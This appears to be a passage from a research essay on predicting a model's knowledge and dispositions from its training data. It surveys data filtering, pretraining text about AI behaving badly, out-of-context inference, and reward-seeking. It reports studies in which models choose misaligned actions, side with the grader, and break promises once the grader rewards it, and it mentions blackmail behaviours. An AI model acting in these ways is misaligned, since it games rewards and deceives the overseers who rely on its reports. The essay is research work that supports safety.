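Suppose the counts for five companies are 12,000, 3,000, 900, 80 and 20. The average is 3,200, which is above the thresholds for OLMo-7B (about 1,000) and GPT-J (about 2,000) but below the one for OLMo-1B (about 4,000). The auditor would predict that a model like OLMo-7B will use a single linear map to get from a company to its chief executive, and that a model like OLMo-1B probably won't. But one company accounts for three quarters of the mentions. Because the thresholds apply to the average over a whole relation, the auditor can't use them to tell whether either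 model will know the executives of the two least-mentioned companies.

The auditor could also use counts to predict specific mistakes the model might make. If the training data mentions a company with its former chief executive 5,000 times and with its current one 400 times, the model may well name the former one when a question about the chief executive gives no date. The auditor could write down this prediction and check it later.

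The audit needs no access to the new model, but its thresholds come from three previously trained models. A much larger model might need fewer mentions. The audit also covers only the first row of the table. It does not show how well the model will write a shareholder letter, or whether the model will present it as genuine.

### Removing knowledge from the corpus

If the facts are hazardous, a developer can respond to such an audit by deleting the documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biological knowledge related to weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark of related but harmless facts, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

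A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on these topics, and the filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strong version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage with higher-quality text. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

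O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the benchmark, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the second version, the models trained on filtered text scored no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge hardly changed.

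The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in filtered models. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the removed topics for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

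We can then predict fairly dependably that a model will lack precise facts if the documents containing them are missing from its corpus. But the model may still be able to use those facts when they are supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and a layperson could answer after reading a paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they had learned to read scientific text from the rest of the corpus. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore still be able to help with the removed topics.

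In another of their experiments, the researchers predicted the wrong direction of an effect, even though they had written the data and chosen the benchmark. They expected that adding documents with false biology to the final training stage would further suppress the filtered models' knowledge. Instead, training on these documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

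Filtering also seems to work less well for dispositions. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for facts because a fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents, while toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Engels and Nanda's finding that deleting fine-tuning prompts did not remove behaviours such as blackmail.

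### How the text portrays AI

Tice and colleagues asked whether a model behaves worse as an AI assistant if its training text describes many AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained four models of the same design on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents.

One model received the ordinary text. For another, the researchers used keyword lists to remove documents about AI and documents with negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the web documents. The remaining two models received the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems choose the harmful option in one model's synthetic documents and the responsible option in the other's.

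The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one of them, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to give it the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios of 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

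| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The last row shows the strongest result, because the effect was just as clear on scenarios that the synthetic documents did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI cause bad behaviour is weaker. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had a weaker preference rather than a harmful one. There was no rise on the textbook questions. The comparison with the filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, but the filter removed nearly a tenth of the documents, and the experiment did not test whether removing an equal amount of other text would matter.

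Some of the effect remained after later training. All four models were fine-tuned on the same 2.15 million conversations, then trained on the same 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about responsible AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

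After fine-tuning, however, the model trained on more text about AI behaving badly chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary text, reversing their earlier ranking. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. An auditor who ranked the corpora by how many badly behaved AI systems they described would have correctly predicted which of these two models was more misaligned after pretraining (on the article questions), but not after fine-tuning.

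The amount of synthetic text was also a poor predictor of misalignment. In another version, the researchers added the responsible examples only in the last billion tokens of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After the same later training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such examples throughout.

Each pretraining condition had only one run, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Training on text about responsible AI also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. And because each question requires a single choice, the test measures a disposition at most. A model that picks the responsible option on the test might still act differently over a long task with tools, which these models were too weak to attempt.

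### Facts that no document states

Both experiments searched for documents on a chosen topic, but a model can also work out facts that none of its training documents state. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could then name the unknown city, such as Paris, without writing out any reasoning. They were not reliable at this kind of inference, and smaller models did worse with complicated cases.

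A place about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid can only be near Paris. A text search would miss this because no single distance reveals it and the name "Paris" never appears next to the code number. A filter that removed every document naming the hidden city would leave all the evidence in place. To predict what the model will learn, an auditor would have to consider combinations of documents, and a million documents form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10¹⁷ groups of three.

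Such inferences can also affect behaviour. Betley and colleagues later found that fine-tuning a model on biographical facts that are each harmless on their own can make it broadly misaligned. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can also pass safety screening.

Automated audits may help, because an existing model can make some of the same inferences as the new one. An auditor could fine-tune last year's model on part of the corpus and test what it has inferred. But a more capable model may connect facts that the older one couldn't, and those inferences are the most important ones to predict for safety.

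### Which variables should an auditor look for?

The mathematical theories do not solve this problem, because they start with a latent variable that someone has already named. Their predictions require a set of related words (such as the months), the transition matrices of a process, or a list of concepts. None of the theories identifies the dangerous variables in a corpus.

The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix come closest to an inventory because they require no labels. On Wikipedia, though, only the strongest ones have recognisable themes. Something as specific as "how to tell whether an overseer is watching" would probably account for very little of the variation in word counts, and might depend on whole situations that word counts can't capture. An auditor could still test for known hazards by choosing words or passages that represent them, but this wouldn't reveal unknown ones.

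Finding a hazardous variable would also not be enough to predict a model's goals, since a model can represent an agent's aims without adopting them. Almost any large corpus describes liars, tyrants and people who evade supervision, so checking for the presence of deception couldn't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Forecasters would need to predict which character the model will take on as an assistant. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that text about AI systems affects this, but they do not provide a rule for calculating it from the corpus.

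### One dataset, several solutions

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that alignment needs a science of how patterns in data shape structure inside the model, and how that structure shapes behaviour in new situations. They point out that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, so developers are already trying to program models indirectly without understanding how the data shapes them. They also argue that testing the finished model isn't enough, because networks that perform equally well on the training data can behave differently elsewhere.

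They use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, to show how training could miss its target even when the data specifies the intended behaviour perfectly. Suppose there are two solutions. The intended one fits the data slightly better, but it is complex because it includes many exceptions and moral distinctions. The other is a simple shortcut that is usually right. Let Δℓ be the shortcut's additional loss per training example, and Δλ the additional complexity of the intended solution. For large n, a Bayesian learner with n examples favours the shortcut roughly as long as

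n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ.

If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.001, the right side is 10,000, and the learner favours the shortcut until it has seen about 117,000 examples. If the shortcut is wrong less often, so Δℓ is 0.0001, the learner favours it until about 1.4 million examples. Rare exceptions therefore take the most data to learn, and they may be the cases that matter most for safety.

The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian learner, while real networks learn by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers trained on regression problems first approached a simple general solution and later settled on a more complex one that memorised the training tasks, as the theory would suggest. Nobody has measured Δλ and Δℓ for honest and dishonest behaviour in a language model, so the inequality cannot yet be used to predict anything about alignment.

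Their paper considers two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, since it has produced today's models. They answer that engineers also built steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The second is that the links may be too complicated to understand, which they concede is quite plausible for the degree of understanding that safety requires. The steam-engine comparison gives a reason to want a theory of these links, but it does not show that one is achievable.

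### Training on the model's own answers

Even a complete theory of how pretraining text shapes a model would leave out reinforcement learning, a stage that developers have greatly expanded. In this stage, the model writes several attempts at a task, such as fixing a program, and an automatic grader scores them, for example by running tests. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

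Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the model's own actions help determine what it learns from, which matters for any theory based on data. Before training, an auditor can read the tasks and the grader's rules, but the attempts that the model will learn from do not exist yet and will depend on how earlier rounds of training change the model.

Rewards can also spread traits that the grader never checks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, where selection alone changes the average level of a trait z, the equation is

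change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w.

Here w is the factor by which selection multiplies each individual's share of the population, and Cov(w, z) measures how much w and z vary together. For a model, the individuals are its possible answers.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a programming task, and four of them discuss what the tests probably check. Three of these four pass, compared with two of the other six. If training multiplies the weight of passing answers by 1.2 and of failing ones by 0.8, the answers that discuss the tests have a total weight of 3 × 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.4 out of 10. The share of answers with this trait has risen from 40% to 44% in one round, although the grader only ran the tests. *Trait Hitchhiking* illustrates the effect in a simulation with 512 tasks and 16 possible actions for each. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and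 rarer if they correlated negatively.

To use the equation as a forecast, an auditor would need to know how a trait correlates with reward among the model's own answers. That correlation can change as the model improves. For example, discussing the tests might increase a model's reward while it is weak at programming but make no difference once it is strong.

Pretraining data also has some influence on the outcome of reinforcement learning, because it shapes the model's starting point. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies what is already common. If a model makes 16 attempts at a task, a strategy with a 10% chance per attempt appears at least once 81% of the time. One with a 1% chance appears 15% of the time, and training can't reward it when it doesn't appear. Pretraining text that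 makes a strategy slightly more likely at the start could therefore have a large effect by the end. Tice and colleagues did not test whether their models' dispositions would survive reinforcement learning.

### Learning to please the grader

Reward-seeking is a trait of particular concern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to do what they intend. The two models behave differently when the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions, or when no grader is present.

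The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents about invented, conflicting preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a Python loop and users preferred another. In a second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so a change in behaviour had to come from the model's own inference. If both copies followed the grader's preference, the original model counted as reward-seeking. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target on short Python tasks.

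They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided more with the grader, while the balance between other parties changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

Another test made the model choose between honesty and success, since it could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

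| Copy of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Both copies came from the same run and had the same pretraining, so an audit of the pretraining corpus could not have predicted the difference between them. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic found a related change inside Claude Fable 5. Linear probes on the model's representations could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not, and this distinction grew over training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using that representation.

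Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to say why. A forecaster who had seen only the o3 results would probably have been wrong about Olmo 3.

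*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a run has 1,000 training steps spread across ten kinds of task. A trick that works for one kind gets about 100 chances to be useful, while reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader will reward, can be useful in all 1,000. With a hundred kinds of task, each trick gets only about ten chances, but reward-seeking still gets 1,000. In the toy model, with enough diversity, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

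Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training pipelines. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

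A developer can make this prediction before the run begins, because they already know how varied the tasks will be. It gives the direction of change but not the rate. Measuring the pressures requires answers from a model, so the framework is better suited to forecasting the next stage of a run than to predicting its outcome from the pretraining text.

### What would a fair test look like?

Most of the evidence for foresight comes from researchers who explained a result after seeing it, or who tested a single hypothesis. Hindsight can make an outcome look predictable when it wasn't. According to Turner, Soligo and colleagues, experts surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was published found it highly unexpected, although several explanations appeared within a year.

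A blind test would separate the forecasters from the people who train the model. The forecasters would receive the corpus, the model's design and the full training plan, including the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, but would have no access to the new model or any saved copy of it. Before training began, they would submit probabilities for specific outcomes, such as "after fine-tuning, this model will choose the misaligned action on more than 30% of these questions". The trainers would fix the questions, prompts and thresholds in advance, and nobody could change a forecast once it was submitted.

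The forecasts should cover knowledge, capabilities, dispositions and goals separately, because accurate forecasts of knowledge could otherwise hide inaccurate forecasts of goals. The trainers should also measure the model after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The ranking of Tice and colleagues' models changed between the first two stages, so a forecast that is right at one stage may be wrong at the next.

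To be useful, the forecasts would have to beat simple alternatives, such as predicting that the new model will behave like the previous one, counting keywords, or letting a language model read samples of the corpus and guess. Some of the corpora should contain nothing unusual, so that a forecaster who always predicts trouble scores poorly. Others should imply facts that no document states, planted by someone who doesn't tell the forecasters.

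Forecasts of unknown hazards need a different format, because a list of questions would reveal what to look for. Forecasters could name a limited number of behaviours they expect, and a separate team could search the trained model without seeing their list. The limit is important because, if 5 of 100 conceivable hazards are real, someone who names all 100 will include those 5 without having predicted which ones would appear.

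The test would also need many models. Suppose the trainers prepare eight pairs of corpora, and the forecasters have to say which corpus in each pair will produce the more misaligned model. Someone guessing would get at least six right about 14% of the time, so six correct answers would be weak evidence. Guessing would get all eight right only once in 256 attempts. Repeating each training run with different random initial weights would show which differences between models are larger than chance variation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied simpler agents on this scale, using over 100 training sequences and testing behaviour in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

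Pretraining sixteen models of the size that Tice and colleagues used would take about 320,000 H100 hours. To use less compute, trainers could adapt their late-stage method by making copies of one pretrained model and training each copy on a different billion tokens. At the same compute per token, that would take roughly 40 H100 hours per copy. This version would test whether forecasters can predict the effects of pretraining-style text, but not whether they can predict what a model learns from an entire corpus.

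Researchers could begin with existing models. O'Brien and Tice and their colleagues have released sets of models that share a design but were trained on different text. The models' scores are already published, but forecasters could still predict measurements that nobody has made. For example, they could use the text left after filtering to calculate how the filtered model's vectors for the names of the removed topics should be arranged, then compare the prediction with the actual vectors.
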